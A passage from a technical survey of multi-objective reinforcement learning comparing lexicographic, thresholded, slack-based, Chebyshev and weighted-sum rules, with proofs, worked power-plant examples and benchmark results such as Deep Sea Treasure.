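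A dictatorial first objective is easier to accept when many policies can satisfy it completely. If it counts violations of a rule that the agent can keep with certainty, such as never opening a particular valve, then all policies that keep the rule tie, and the next objective ranks them. "Do not kill" can work like this if it concerns only the agent's own actions, but "minimise deaths" can't, because the agent could almost always do more. Shakerinava and colleagues recommend lexicographic objectives only where trade-offs are unacceptable, which they think may be uncommon. They suggest keeping an AI system inside a sandbox as one application.

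The highest-priority objective can also differ between states. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), each state belongs to a context with its own order of objectives, and a ranking of the contexts settles cases where more than one applies.

### Why no single number can represent the order

Shakerinava and colleagues study an axiom called *Safety First*, which contradicts the continuity axiom for lotteries. Under Safety First, any lottery with a chance of an unsafe outcome is worse than every safe lottery. Suppose full output is better than reduced output, both are safe, and an explosion is unsafe. Continuity requires some mixture of full output and an explosion to be better than reduced output. Safety First makes every such mixture worse than reduced output, even if the chance of an explosion is one in a billion.

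In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that lotteries still have expected utilities when a ranking satisfies the other three axioms but not necessarily continuity. These utilities are vectors, and the ranking compares them lexicographically. For Safety First, Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough. A safe outcome gets (0, $u$), where $u$ is its ordinary utility, and an unsafe one gets (−1, 0), so the expected first number is minus the probability of an unsafe outcome. In their example, each move from certain squares of a grid carries a 10% risk. From one square the agent gives up large rewards to take a safer route, but from another, where both routes are equally risky, it pursues the rewards.

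The usual approach of giving each policy one number and choosing the highest can't reproduce the full lexicographic order. Rodriguez-Soto credits this result to the economist Gérard Debreu. The standard proof is by contradiction and starts from the assumption that some function $f$ represents the order on all pairs of scores from 0 to 10.

1. For every output score $x$, the vector $(x, 1)$ ranks above $(x, 0)$. So $f(x, 1)$ is larger than $f(x, 0)$, and there is an interval between them.
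2. If $x'$ is larger than $x$, then $(x', 0)$ ranks above $(x, 1)$. So the interval for $x'$ lies entirely above the interval for $x$.
3. Every interval contains a fraction. Since the intervals don't overlap, each $x$ has a different fraction.
4. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 10 than there are fractions, so $f$ can't exist.

The proof needs a continuum of value vectors, which an agent has once it may randomise.

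### When a large weight is enough

With finitely many policies, a weighted sum can reproduce the order. Let $\delta$ be the smallest non-zero gap between two policies' first scores, and $D$ the largest gap between their second scores. Then the sum

$$W V_1 + V_2, \qquad W > D/\delta,$$

ranks all the policies lexicographically, because no difference on the second objective can make up for a difference on the first. The power plant's three deterministic policies have output scores of 10, 4 and 0, so $\delta$ is 4, and $D$ is 10. With a weight of 3 on output, A scores 30, C scores 16 and B scores 10.

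If the agent may randomise, a large weight puts the right policy first but misorders some of the policies below it. Rodriguez-Soto gives an example with three actions worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The sum $10V_1 + V_2$ ranks (1, 1) first, as the lexicographic order does. But it ranks (0.95, 1), a mixture of the last two actions, above (1, 0), by 10.5 to 10, while the lexicographic order ranks (1, 0) higher. Raising the weight corrects this pair but leaves the same error for mixtures closer to (1, 1). For the same reason, no Markovian reward reproduces the whole ranking of policies.

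A weighted sum can preserve the best policy under strict priorities because a finite problem has finitely many deterministic, stationary policies, and one of them always maximises a weighted sum. Rodriguez-Soto extends the result to any complete and transitive ranking that has a best policy in each state, by showing that some utility function has the same best policies. But the proof constructs that function by assigning numbers to the best policies' values and zero to everything else, so a designer would have to know the best policies before writing the function.

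Finding a large enough weight can also be hard. Ten actions in each of 100 states give $10^{100}$ deterministic policies, and the designer doesn't know the smallest gap between their values on the first objective. If the designer picks a very large weight to be safe, the second objective can become smaller than the errors in the agent's estimates of the first.

A formula meant to express priorities can also fail to do so. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a method for training a model to generate scientific ideas, scores each idea on five primary and four secondary yes-or-no checks. If an idea passes at least four primary checks, its reward is the number of primary checks it passes. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of checks it passes. So an idea that passes three primary checks and all four secondary ones gets 7, while one that passes all nine gets 5, which violates strong Pareto. Giving five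 points for each primary check and one for each secondary check would have expressed the priority correctly.

### Thresholds

An exact lexicographic order gives the second objective almost no influence, because that objective only breaks ties in the first. Measured scores rarely tie, and learned estimates almost never do. Even a tiny difference in the first objective therefore decides the ranking, so (10, 0) ranks above (9.999, 10).

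Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári proposed thresholds as a remedy in 1998. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes the resulting rule. For each objective except the last, the designer chooses a level $\tau_i$ that is good enough, and the rule compares $\min(V_i, \tau_i)$ instead of $V_i$. With a threshold of 8 on output, (8.5, 9) beats (10, 0), because both have enough output and the first has cleaner water. But (8, 0) still beats (7, 10), because an output of 7 is below the threshold.

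These two comparisons show that neither objective is a dictator. With fixed thresholds, the rule is also complete, transitive and independent of the other options, and it satisfies weak Pareto. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the designer has supplied a fact that the rankings don't contain, namely that 8 is enough. The rule violates strong Pareto, since (10, 4) ties with (8, 4), but the designer can fix this by breaking remaining ties with the original scores.

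### Slack

A designer who doesn't know what level is attainable can instead specify *slack*, how far below the best score they will accept. Tercan and Prabhu compare a traveller who must arrive within 30 minutes (a threshold) with one who accepts a journey 20% slower than the fastest (slack).

Suppose the operator tolerates a loss of 1 on output. The simplest version of the rule compares policies in pairs. If two policies' output scores are within 1 of each other, the rule picks the one with the higher score on clean water.

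| Pair | Gap in output | Deciding objective | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) and (9.2, 5) | 0.8 | Water | (9.2, 5) |
| (9.2, 5) and (8.5, 9) | 0.7 | Water | (8.5, 9) |
| (8.5, 9) and (10, 0) | 1.5 | Output | (10, 0) |

This is a cycle, so the rule violates transitivity and leaves the agent with no best policy. The psychologist Amos Tversky described the same rule in 1969 as a *lexicographic semiorder*, in a study of people whose choices form cycles.

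Skalse and colleagues avoid the cycle by measuring slack from the best available score. The agent discards every policy whose output is more than 1 below the best, then chooses the one with the cleanest water from the rest. With all three policies available, the best output is 10, so the agent discards (8.5, 9) and chooses (9.2, 5). Without (10, 0), the best output is 9.2, so it keeps both remaining policies and chooses (8.5, 9).

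This version violates independence. An agent that has settled on (8.5, 9) and then discovers (10, 0) will switch to (9.2, 5), giving up 4 points of clean water for 0.7 of output because of a policy it never uses. The same thing happened with the Chebyshev rule when its ideal point depended on the options. A fixed threshold avoids both problems, but the designer has to know where to set it.

### How an agent learns priorities

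Skalse and colleagues developed two families of learning algorithms. The first extends *Q-learning*, a standard method in which the agent estimates the total future reward from each action in each state. Here it keeps a separate estimate $Q_i$ for every objective. To choose an action, it takes these steps:

- It keeps the actions whose $Q_1$ is within a tolerance $\tau$ of the highest.
- Among those, it keeps the actions whose $Q_2$ is within $\tau$ of the highest that remains, and so on down the list.
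- It picks at random from whatever is left, and occasionally tries an arbitrary action to explore.

After each move the agent updates its estimates. For objective $i$, it assumes that its next action will come from $\Delta_i$, the set of actions that the higher priorities have left in place:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q_i(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r_i + \gamma_i \max_{a' \in \Delta_i(s')} Q_i(s',a') \Big].$$

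Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $s'$ is the next state. Without the restriction to $\Delta_i$, the agent would expect clean water from actions that its first objective forbids.

This method provably finds a lexicographically best policy in finite problems if the agent keeps trying every action and the tolerance is smaller than every gap between two actions' true values. Taken literally, that condition excludes exact ties, and without ties the first objective would decide everything. The proof works if the condition covers only non-zero gaps. The tolerance then absorbs estimation errors but does not let the agent trade output for water.

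A larger tolerance allows trades, and these can add up because the agent may use the tolerance at every step. Skalse and colleagues show that the eventual loss on the first objective is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, this bound is 10 points. They prove the same bound for the second objective but show that no such guarantee is possible for the third or later objectives without further assumptions.

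*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) applies a similar filter to planning with known probabilities. Its first objective can be the largest single cost along a route instead of the total, but the planner then has to include the largest cost so far in the state.

The second family adjusts a neural network policy directly by *policy gradients*, which are estimates of how small changes to the network would affect each objective. Suppose the agent has reached a level $k_1$ on its first objective $K_1$. It then maximises

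$$K_2 + \lambda\,(K_1 - k_1 + \tau),$$

where the multiplier $\lambda$ rises whenever $K_1$ falls below $k_1 - \tau$. At any moment the agent is therefore following a weighted sum, but the weights keep changing to protect the first objective. It learns all the objectives at once, with faster learning rates for the higher priorities.

### What happened in the experiments

Skalse and colleagues first tested how learning time depends on the number of objectives. In each trial they used 30 random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and they found that learning time grew more slowly than the number of objectives. They then compared their algorithms with three constrained learning algorithms on three safety tasks, running each algorithm ten times per task. The lexicographic agents had to minimise a safety cost first and maximise reward second.

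In the first task, the agent balanced a pole on a cart and incurred a cost for leaving a safe region. The Q-learning version earned the most reward of the safer methods, about as much as algorithms that ignored the cost, but it sometimes left the region. The policy-gradient versions incurred less cost but also earned less reward.

The second task was a grid with unsafe squares, where each step had a 10% chance of moving the agent in a random direction. The Q-learning version was the safest of all the algorithms and earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near its starting square. A strict priority on safety can be expected to produce this behaviour when every journey carries some risk. The policy-gradient versions earned the most reward and were about as safe as two of the constrained algorithms.

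In the third task, a car crossed a busy junction for a reward of 10, with a penalty of 1 for each collision. All the algorithms collided about as often as an agent that acted at random, but still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully. A designer who put safety first might disagree, because an agent that can't learn which actions are safer treats them as tied on safety and pursues its second objective.

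### Why an agent may never reach its goal

Tercan and Prabhu found that thresholds and slack can fail even in a tiny maze. The agent's first objective is to reach a goal, and its second is to avoid bad squares. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad square, while a detour that avoids it takes four. The agent should take the detour, since both routes reach the goal and only the detour avoids the bad square.

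Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. At the start, the direct route is worth 90 on the first objective and the detour is worth 72.9, so the agent needs a slack of at least 17.1 to take the detour. One step from the goal, finishing is worth 100, and walking into a wall first is worth 90. With a slack of 10 or more, the agent may walk into the wall instead of finishing. No single slack both allows the detour and ensures that the agent finishes. Tercan and Prabhu show that a suitable slack exists only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, but designers usually choose a discount factor close to 1.

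The agent can keep delaying because the value of each delay assumes that it will go straight to the goal afterwards, but at the next step it has the same slack again. Thresholds fail in a similar way. A threshold of 100 makes the agent take the direct route, and one low enough to allow the detour also lets it walk into the wall. The theorem of Shakerinava and colleagues implies that strict lexicographic orders don't have this problem.

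In a longer maze, the agent meets four rows of bad squares, two with a penalty of 5 and two with a penalty of 4. A designer might want it to avoid only the worse rows, but no uniform threshold or slack produces that policy. Each detour adds two steps, and because of discounting, the same delay lowers the discounted return more near the goal. A slack that allows a detour around the last row, which is one of the worse ones, therefore allows all the earlier detours.

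Tercan and Prabhu propose a policy-gradient method that improves the most important objective still below its threshold, using only changes that shouldn't harm the objectives ranked above it. In a maze like the first one, 4 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When the first objective was to avoid bad squares and the second was to arrive quickly, 7 of 10 runs did. The method can therefore learn what the older methods could not, but it doesn't do so reliably.

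### Newer methods

*LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method. At each update, the agent looks for a change that doesn't reduce any higher-priority objective and is as close as possible to the change that would most improve the lowest-priority one. It also spends some updates on only the top few objectives, chosen at random, so that the lower ones don't dominate its early experience.

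The test used a square map where the agent had to stay in bounds, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The table gives average scores over ten runs. The maximum score for staying in bounds is 100, and an obstacle score of 0 means no collisions.

| Method | In bounds | Obstacle | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tercan and Prabhu | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues, policy gradient | 100 | −20 | 740 |
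| Qiu, Wang and colleagues | 98 | 0 | 427 |

With both older methods, the agent drove through the obstacle to reach the goal, although avoiding the obstacle had the higher priority. The agent went around it when using the new method. In a test with two goals, the new method again kept the agent clear of the obstacle, and the agent reached both goals whichever one had priority.

A strict lexicographic ranking of the table's results would still put the new method last, because 98 is less than 100. Its authors attribute the missing two points to random exploration during training and count the objective as achieved. That is sensible, but it means that even comparing lexicographic methods requires some slack.

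They also trained a simulated humanoid to stay upright first, move forward second and save energy third. A standard algorithm using a fixed weighted sum of the rewards scored 571 for staying upright and 62 for moving forward. The lexicographic method scored 543 and 108, and used less energy. The weighted sum did better under the intended priorities because staying upright came first, but the 28-point difference is well within the variation between runs, with five runs per method.

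## Why weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of a Pareto front

When there are finitely many policies, for every lexicographic order some weighted sum picks the same best policy. So if no weighted sum can put a policy first, no lexicographic order can either. For example, the power plant's policy C, worth (4, 4), is on the Pareto front of the deterministic policies, but every choice of weights ranks A, worth (10, 0), or B, worth (0, 10), above it.

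### A line that slides outward

Plot each policy as a point, with output on the horizontal axis and clean water on the vertical one. If output has weight $w$ and water has weight $1-w$, all the points with the same weighted sum $c$ lie on a straight line:

$$w V_1 + (1-w) V_2 = c.$$

The weights determine only the slope of the line, so raising $c$ moves it up and to the right without turning it. The maximum weighted sum is the largest $c$ for which the line still passes through an available point, and the policy at that point ranks first.

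A rubber band stretched around all the points would enclose their *convex hull*, the region that contains every weighted average of the points. The last place a sliding line touches this region is always on the band. The band runs straight from A to B through (5, 5), and C lies inside it, so a line of any slope passes C before it has passed both A and B.

A scores $10w$ and B scores $10(1-w)$. These add up to 10, so the larger is at least 5. C scores $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$, which is at least one point below the higher of the other two scores, whatever the weights.

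A better compromise, such as a policy worth (6, 6), would rank first for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. But a policy worth (4.9, 4.9) would never rank first, even though it is just inside the band.

A policy can rank first, perhaps in a tie, under some non-negative weights (not all zero) exactly when no mixture of the available policies is better on every objective. If a mixture is better on every objective, its weighted sum is higher than the policy's under any such weights. That sum is an average of the weighted sums of the policies in the mixture, so at least one of them must also beat the policy. Conversely, if no mixture is better on every objective, a hyperplane separates the convex hull of the available policies' value vectors from the points that are better on every objective, and the vector perpendicular to it gives the weights.

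A set is *convex* if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Researchers call a Pareto front non-convex, or concave, where it bends inward, as it does at C. Whether it bends inward there depends on the other policies and objectives. Suppose the operator adds quietness as a third objective, on which A and B score 0 and C scores 4, and a new policy scores (0, 0, 10). With a weight of one third on each objective, A, B and the new policy each score about 3.3 and C scores 4, so C ranks first.

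A designer who tries a hundred weights still sees only A and B. As $w$ rises past 0.5, the best policy changes abruptly from B to A. It would do so even if C didn't exist, so the change doesn't reveal that the sum has missed C.

### The three rules on the same policies

The table compares the rules on the plant's deterministic policies. The Chebyshev rows use the ideal point (10, 10), and lower scores are better in those rows. The lexicographic rows give each policy's rank because that rule produces no scores.

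| Rule | A (10, 0) | B (0, 10) | C (4, 4) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | A and B tie |
| Weighted sum, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | A |
| Chebyshev, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | C |
| Chebyshev, weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 4 | 6 | 3.6 | C |
| Chebyshev, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4.2 | A |
| Lexicographic, output first | 1st | 3rd | 2nd | A |
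| Lexicographic, water first | 3rd | 1st | 2nd | B |

The Chebyshev rule ranks C first when the weight on output is between 0.375 and 0.625, and A or B first otherwise. It can rank C first because policies with equal Chebyshev scores lie along a right-angled corner, which fits into a dent in the front where a straight line would not.

A strict order of priority can only choose a policy that is best on the first objective, so it can't choose C, which is second on both. But if an output of 4 counts as good enough, A and C tie on output, and C is chosen because it is better on water. Any policy on the front can be chosen this way by setting the threshold on each objective except the last to that policy's own score. Another policy could then rank at least as high only if it matched or exceeded the chosen policy on every objective, so it would have to dominate the chosen policy or have the same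 value vector.

### What randomising changes

Weighted sums lose nothing by missing C if the operator lets the controller choose randomly between A and B at the start of each episode and judges policies by their averages. Choosing A with probability $p$ gives an average of $(10p, 10-10p)$, so varying $p$ covers the whole line between A and B, including (5, 5), which dominates C and removes it from the front. In general, mixing policies this way fills in the whole convex hull, so every policy on the new front can rank first under some weighted sum.

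Most reinforcement learning algorithms, however, look for stationary policies, which randomise in each state instead of once at the start. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the value vectors of such policies form an irregular shape, but they prove that the set is convex when rewards are discounted and there are finitely many states and actions.

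The result isn't obvious, because averaging two policies' action probabilities doesn't average their values. Suppose each episode has two shifts, and in each shift the controller either runs the plant hard or treats the waste. Running hard twice is worth (10, 0), treating twice is worth (0, 10), and doing one of each is worth (4, 4). Tossing a separate coin in each shift gives the first two results a quarter of the time each and the third half the time, which averages (4.5, 4.5). Tossing a coin in the first shift and repeating that choice in the second is better, averaging (5, 5). This policy is stationary as long as the state in the second shift shows what the controller did in the first.

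One proof finds the right probabilities by counting visits. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The policy's value vector is then

$$\mathbf{V} = \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\, \mathbf{r}(s,a).$$

1. The visits to each state must match the ways of getting there. If $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, then $\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, x(s,a)$.
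2. These equations are linear, so if the visits of two policies satisfy them, the average of those visits does too.
3. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy the equations are the visits of some stationary policy. In state $s$ it takes action $a$ with probability $x(s,a) / \sum_b x(s,b)$.
4. Values are linear in the visits, so this policy's value vector is the average of the other two.

In the two-shift example, only A reaches the state that follows running hard, so under step 3 the controller runs hard again there. Lu and colleagues trace the argument to older work on constrained decision processes and also give their own proof, which moves from one policy to another in small steps.

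Their running example has two states and two actions. From the first state, the four deterministic policies have values (4, 8.5), (6.5, 8), (10, 2.5) and (12.5, 2). None dominates another, but, as with C, no choice of weights makes (10, 2.5) the best. An agent that randomises in the first state can get (10, 4.5), which dominates it.

The theorem applies when the designer judges policies from a fixed starting state or a fixed distribution of starting states. Some stricter definitions of dominance require the better policy to be at least as good from every state. Under this stricter definition, no policy in the same example dominates the one that chooses each action half the time in both states. But starting from the first state, other policies do better on both objectives, so no weighted sum ranks it first.

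### Selecting one mixture

A weighted sum can rank (5, 5) first only in a tie with A, B and every other mixture of the two. This is why Qiu and colleagues call the solutions of a weighted sum "less controllable", even when the agent may randomise.

The example with two states and two actions has the same problem. The sum selects (4, 8.5) if the weight on the first objective is below 1/6, (6.5, 8) if it is between 1/6 and 1/2, and (12.5, 2) if it is above 1/2. The designer can get a mixture only at exactly 1/6 or 1/2, and even there an algorithm may return any policy whose value lies on the edge between two corners. Lu and colleagues point out that a designer doesn't know these weights in advance, and that even a tiny error in them produces a corner again. Most algorithms also favour deterministic policies, which can reach only the corners.

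Lu and colleagues propose adding a small bonus for randomising to every objective, which bends the straight edges outward. For the plant, let the bonus be the entropy of the coin, $-p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$, which is largest for a fair coin. The controller then maximises the weighted sum plus this bonus, and the best probability of choosing A is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(20w - 10)}}.$$

With $w = 0.5$, the only result is (5, 5). With $w = 0.55$ it is about (7.3, 2.7), and with $w = 0.6$ about (8.8, 1.2). The designer can now select a mixture by adjusting the weights. However, the agent randomises a little even when one action is better on every objective, because the bonus rewards randomness itself. A smaller bonus reduces this unnecessary randomness but makes the choice more sensitive to the weights.

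### Where the gap returns

Some operators need to know in advance how the plant will run, so they can't use a controller that chooses at random between pollution and a shutdown. If they allow only deterministic policies, C returns to the front and weighted sums miss it again.

A neural network can bring the gap back even when the operator allows randomness. The theorem assumes that the agent can choose any action probabilities in each state, independently of the other states. Many networks for continuous actions output one average setting and add random noise around it. Suppose full throttle gives A, shutdown gives B and half throttle gives C. Such a network can't represent a coin toss between full throttle and shutdown, because their average is half throttle. So it can't reach (5, 5), and C is again on the Pareto front of what it can achieve. The designer can avoid this by training one network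 for A and another for B, then tossing a coin at the start of each episode to choose which one runs the plant.

This gap is different from the non-convexity of neural network training. That non-convexity is in how performance varies with the network's parameters, and it can trap an algorithm in a poor solution under any of the three rules.

The gap also returns when each episode matters on its own, since a good average doesn't help a river that dies in half of all episodes. If the operator scores each episode by the Chebyshev rule before averaging, C ranks above the coin toss, with a shortfall of 6 against 10, as in the earlier comparison. Biasing the coin doesn't help, because A and B each have a shortfall of 10. A weighted sum still ranks a fair toss above C.

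### Searching for sunken treasure

The best-known experiments on this question use the Deep Sea Treasure benchmark. A submarine starts in the corner of a small grid and can end the episode at any of ten treasures, worth from 1 to 124. More valuable treasures are further away, and each move subtracts one point from a separate time objective. The quickest route to each treasure is on the Pareto front of deterministic policies, which bends inward along its whole length.

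In 2013 Van Moffaert and colleagues trained agents with weights varied in steps of 0.1. With the weighted sum, the agents found only the two extreme solutions, the nearest treasure and the most valuable one. With the Chebyshev rule, they found eight of the ten. They almost never found the treasure worth 24, because one worth 50 is only a single move further and the weights were too widely spaced to pick out the smaller one.

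In that experiment, with the weights fixed at 0.4 on time and 0.6 on treasure, the agent using the Chebyshev rule arrived at six different policies, while the weighted sum always gave the same one. This is a drawback for a designer who has picked weights to express a preference, because that designer would want only the policy the rule ranks first. Van Moffaert and colleagues count it as an advantage, since it offers the user more choice.

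In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) repeated the comparison with standardised software, tuned settings and ten runs per method. They added Pareto Q-learning, which uses no weights. It stores the set of undominated value vectors that could follow each action, so it learns many policies at once.

They also measured *hypervolume*, the size of the region between a set of solutions and a poor reference point. For the plant with reference point (−1, −1), A and B together cover an area of 21, and adding C raises it to 37. Researchers use hypervolume because it increases with both the quality and the variety of the solutions.

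| Method | Solutions found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.7 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.3 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.8 |
| Complete front | 10 | 801.8 |

The weighted sum missed eight solutions but lost only 3% of the hypervolume, because on this task the two extreme solutions cover most of the region. A method can therefore score well on hypervolume and still give the user very few solutions to choose from.

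The geometry predicts the weighted sum's result. With the discounting that Shah and Jeewa use, the nearest treasure is worth (1, −1) and the most valuable one (18.61, −8.64), with the treasure score first and the time penalty second. One solution in between is worth (13.71, −8.33). An agent that goes for the most valuable treasure 72% of the time and the nearest one otherwise averages about (13.71, −6.5), which is the same average treasure score in less time. A designer who cares only about averages and accepts randomness therefore loses nothing when the weighted sum misses the solutions in between, so Deep Sea Treasure is evidence only about deterministic policies.

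The Chebyshev rule's result is harder to explain. In theory the rule can rank any of the ten solutions first, but the agents ended training with only three. Shah and Jeewa saw the agents find further solutions and then lose them, and they suspect that scalarization favours certain regions of the front. Another likely cause is Van Moffaert and colleagues' algorithm, which applies the rule afresh in every state. As in Rodriguez-Soto's example, an agent that does this can abandon its plan halfway. The theorem covers policies that minimise the worst shortfall over the whole episode, and this algorithm doesn't reliably find them. It is less clear why the same algorithm found eight solutions in 2013, though the two experiments differed in training length and in how much the agents explored.

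### When the weighted sum does better

Shah and Jeewa's second task reversed the ranking. In Four-Room, a larger grid, the agent collects three kinds of object, each with its own objective. Training with 64 combinations of weights under each rule gave a hypervolume of 71 for the weighted sum and 49 for the Chebyshev rule. The weighted sum also found more solutions, 12 against 9 in the results table and 14 against 11 in the text. The true front is unknown, so these figures don't show how many solutions either rule missed, but they do show that most of the 64 combinations led to duplicates or to nothing useful. Pareto Q-learning was impractical here because its tables grow too large for a grid of this size.

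A weighted sum can also fail for reasons other than the shape of the front. In a second experiment by Van Moffaert and colleagues, an underpowered car had to rock its way out of a valley while minimizing time, accelerations and reversals. With 64 combinations of weights, the Chebyshev rule produced 38 undominated policies and the weighted sum produced 25. But under the weighted sum, the car failed to leave the valley within the 500-step limit for most combinations. When time has a low weight, this failure makes sense, because a car that hardly uses its engine accelerates and reverses less. At other weights, it suggests that the agent hadn't finished learning. The difference between 38 and 25 therefore reflects both the shape of the front and poor training.

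### Journeys that can fail

Chance events make non-linear rules harder to learn. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a thresholded lexicographic rule instead of the Chebyshev rule. In its test problem, a spaceship delivers a shipment to another planet and flies home. On each leg it can fly directly, fly indirectly or teleport, which differ in speed and in the risk of losing the ship. The agent must make the trip as fast as possible while keeping an average success rate of at least 88%.

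There are only nine deterministic policies, and the best one flies out directly and returns indirectly. Standard Q-learning with vector rewards found it in 1 of 20 runs. When Ding and colleagues gradually reduced the learning rate to zero, which removes much of the noise from the estimates, all 20 runs settled on the same wrong policy, flying out indirectly and returning directly.

This happens because the agent decides about the return flight only if it has survived the outward one. At that point, its estimates leave out the ships lost on the way, and a direct flight home seems safe enough. But the average success rate includes those ships, so to decide correctly, the agent has to account for episodes that never reached its current state. Any non-linear rule applied after averaging, including the Chebyshev rule, can have this problem. A weighted sum avoids it because what happens in other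 episodes adds the same amount to every option the agent still has.

Ding and colleagues tried several repairs. Giving a reward of −1 for a lost ship led to the right policy in all 20 runs, because the agent's running total then reflected the risk of the outward flight. But when they added one more stop, the same reward led to the wrong policy again. A new algorithm that also keeps statistics on the episodes that did not pass through the current state found the right policy in all 20 runs of the original task.

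Noise in the estimates is a separate problem. Under a weighted sum with weights that add up to 1, an error of 0.5 in one estimate can't make the agent choose an action that is more than 0.5 worse. A threshold rule has no such limit. In an example from Ding and colleagues, one action is worth (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6), with a 100-point penalty for falling short on the first objective. With a threshold of 8.8, the first action has a utility of 5 and the second −94. If the agent overestimates the second action's first score by 0.5, both actions appear to pass, and it chooses the second, which is 99 points worse. They present this as a problem for non-linear rules in general, but an error of 0.5 in one estimate changes the Chebyshev score by at most 0.5 times that objective's weight.

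### Deep learning

For large problems, a neural network has to replace the tables. *GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of test problems in which an agent distributes a city's resources among competing demands. The designer can set the shape of the front by choosing the objective functions. The agent is a single network that takes the weights as an input, so it doesn't need retraining when the user's preferences change. Jiang and colleagues trained it with the smooth version of the Chebyshev rule and compared it with three other methods over five runs each.

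On a simple problem with a convex front, the network reached the full hypervolume of the ideal front, computed by listing every possible allocation. On the two hardest non-convex problems, it reached only 28% and 30% of the ideal hypervolume, and the other methods did worse. The 28% result had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

Besides being non-convex, those problems were difficult because some objectives gave no reward until production passed a certain level. A network that moved gradually from one allocation to another therefore wasted resources on production that earned nothing. Jiang and colleagues report that the smooth Chebyshev rule was the most robust of the rules they tried on strongly non-convex fronts, including weighted sums, but they give no figures for that comparison. Their main results show that using a rule suited to such fronts is far from enough to recover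 them.

Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, compared the rules on a robot that searches an area for objects. The robot has to find as many objects as it can, explore the whole area, and spend little time in a zone where it would disturb wildlife. They trained it in simulation with eight sets of weights and five runs for each.

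| Method | Hypervolume |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.199 |
| Plain Chebyshev | 0.122 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, least smoothing | 0.125 |
| Smooth Chebyshev, most smoothing | 0.200 |
| Full adaptive method | 0.291 |

The plain Chebyshev rule, which can reach the most policies in theory, did worst. It updates the network only for the objective that is furthest behind, so the network can lose what it has learned about the others. More smoothing brought the results closer to those of the weighted sum, as expected from the formula.

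The full method starts with a lot of smoothing and gradually reduces it. It adds smoothing again when the objectives pull the network in opposite directions. When an update for one objective would harm another, the method removes the harmful part of the update.

Most of the improvement seems to come from that last step. Without it, the full method scored 0.187, slightly below the weighted sum. With it and the other additions in place, the choice of smoothing hardly mattered. Murillo-González and colleagues got 0.276 with almost none, 0.290 with a fixed moderate amount, and 0.262 with the largest fixed amount, which makes the rule nearly linear. Comparing these three scores is the fairest test of the scalarization itself, because only the smoothing differs. The less linear versions scored higher, but the difference was about as large as the variation in the results.

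In the formulas, the Chebyshev weights affect how the network learns to estimate values, but the policy update adds up the adjusted changes for all objectives without weighting them. The robot's success therefore gives little evidence about whether the Chebyshev rule recovers policies that a weighted sum misses.

### Fronts with little to choose between

The shape of the front matters only if the objectives conflict. *Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich et al., 2026) studies coding agents that combine a language model with a *harness*, the prompts, tools and control software around it. Another model repeatedly edited the harness, and an evolutionary search, without reinforcement learning, kept the edits that improved it. The two objectives were how often the agent's code passed its functional tests and how often it resisted known attacks.

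Yu and colleagues used the Chebyshev rule with several sets of weights, and noted that weighted sums miss non-convex parts of a front. On their benchmarks, however, better harnesses often improved both objectives. In the extreme case, where one harness is best on both, the front is a single point and any rule with positive weights can select it. They conclude that the main benefit of the Chebyshev rule here was to keep pressure on whichever objective was furthest behind.

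They compared ways of accepting an edit while keeping the rest of the method fixed. The percentages are averages over three runs on the same 30 tasks used for the search.

| Rule for accepting an edit | Functional | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 70.0 | 73.3 | 70.0 |
| One objective at a time, in turn | 70.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| Fixed minimum for security | 70.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Chebyshev | 76.7 | 93.3 | 76.7 |

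The fixed minimum did badly because the search was not rewarded for security above the minimum. The Chebyshev rule did best, and it beat the weighted sum on security by a large margin, equivalent to six tasks out of 30. For code that was both functional and secure, which is what Yu and colleagues wanted, the margin was equivalent to two tasks.

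## Whether one scalar reward can express each rule

With a weighted sum, the designer can apply the weights to the reward at each step and train the agent with any ordinary algorithm. The Chebyshev rule and strict priorities needed special algorithms, and several of those failed on small problems. It would be simpler to find a single reward that makes an ordinary agent rank policies as these two rules do.

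### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton conjectured that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of one scalar reward, a claim known as the *reward hypothesis*. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which conditions a goal has to meet for the hypothesis to be true, but neither affirm nor reject it.

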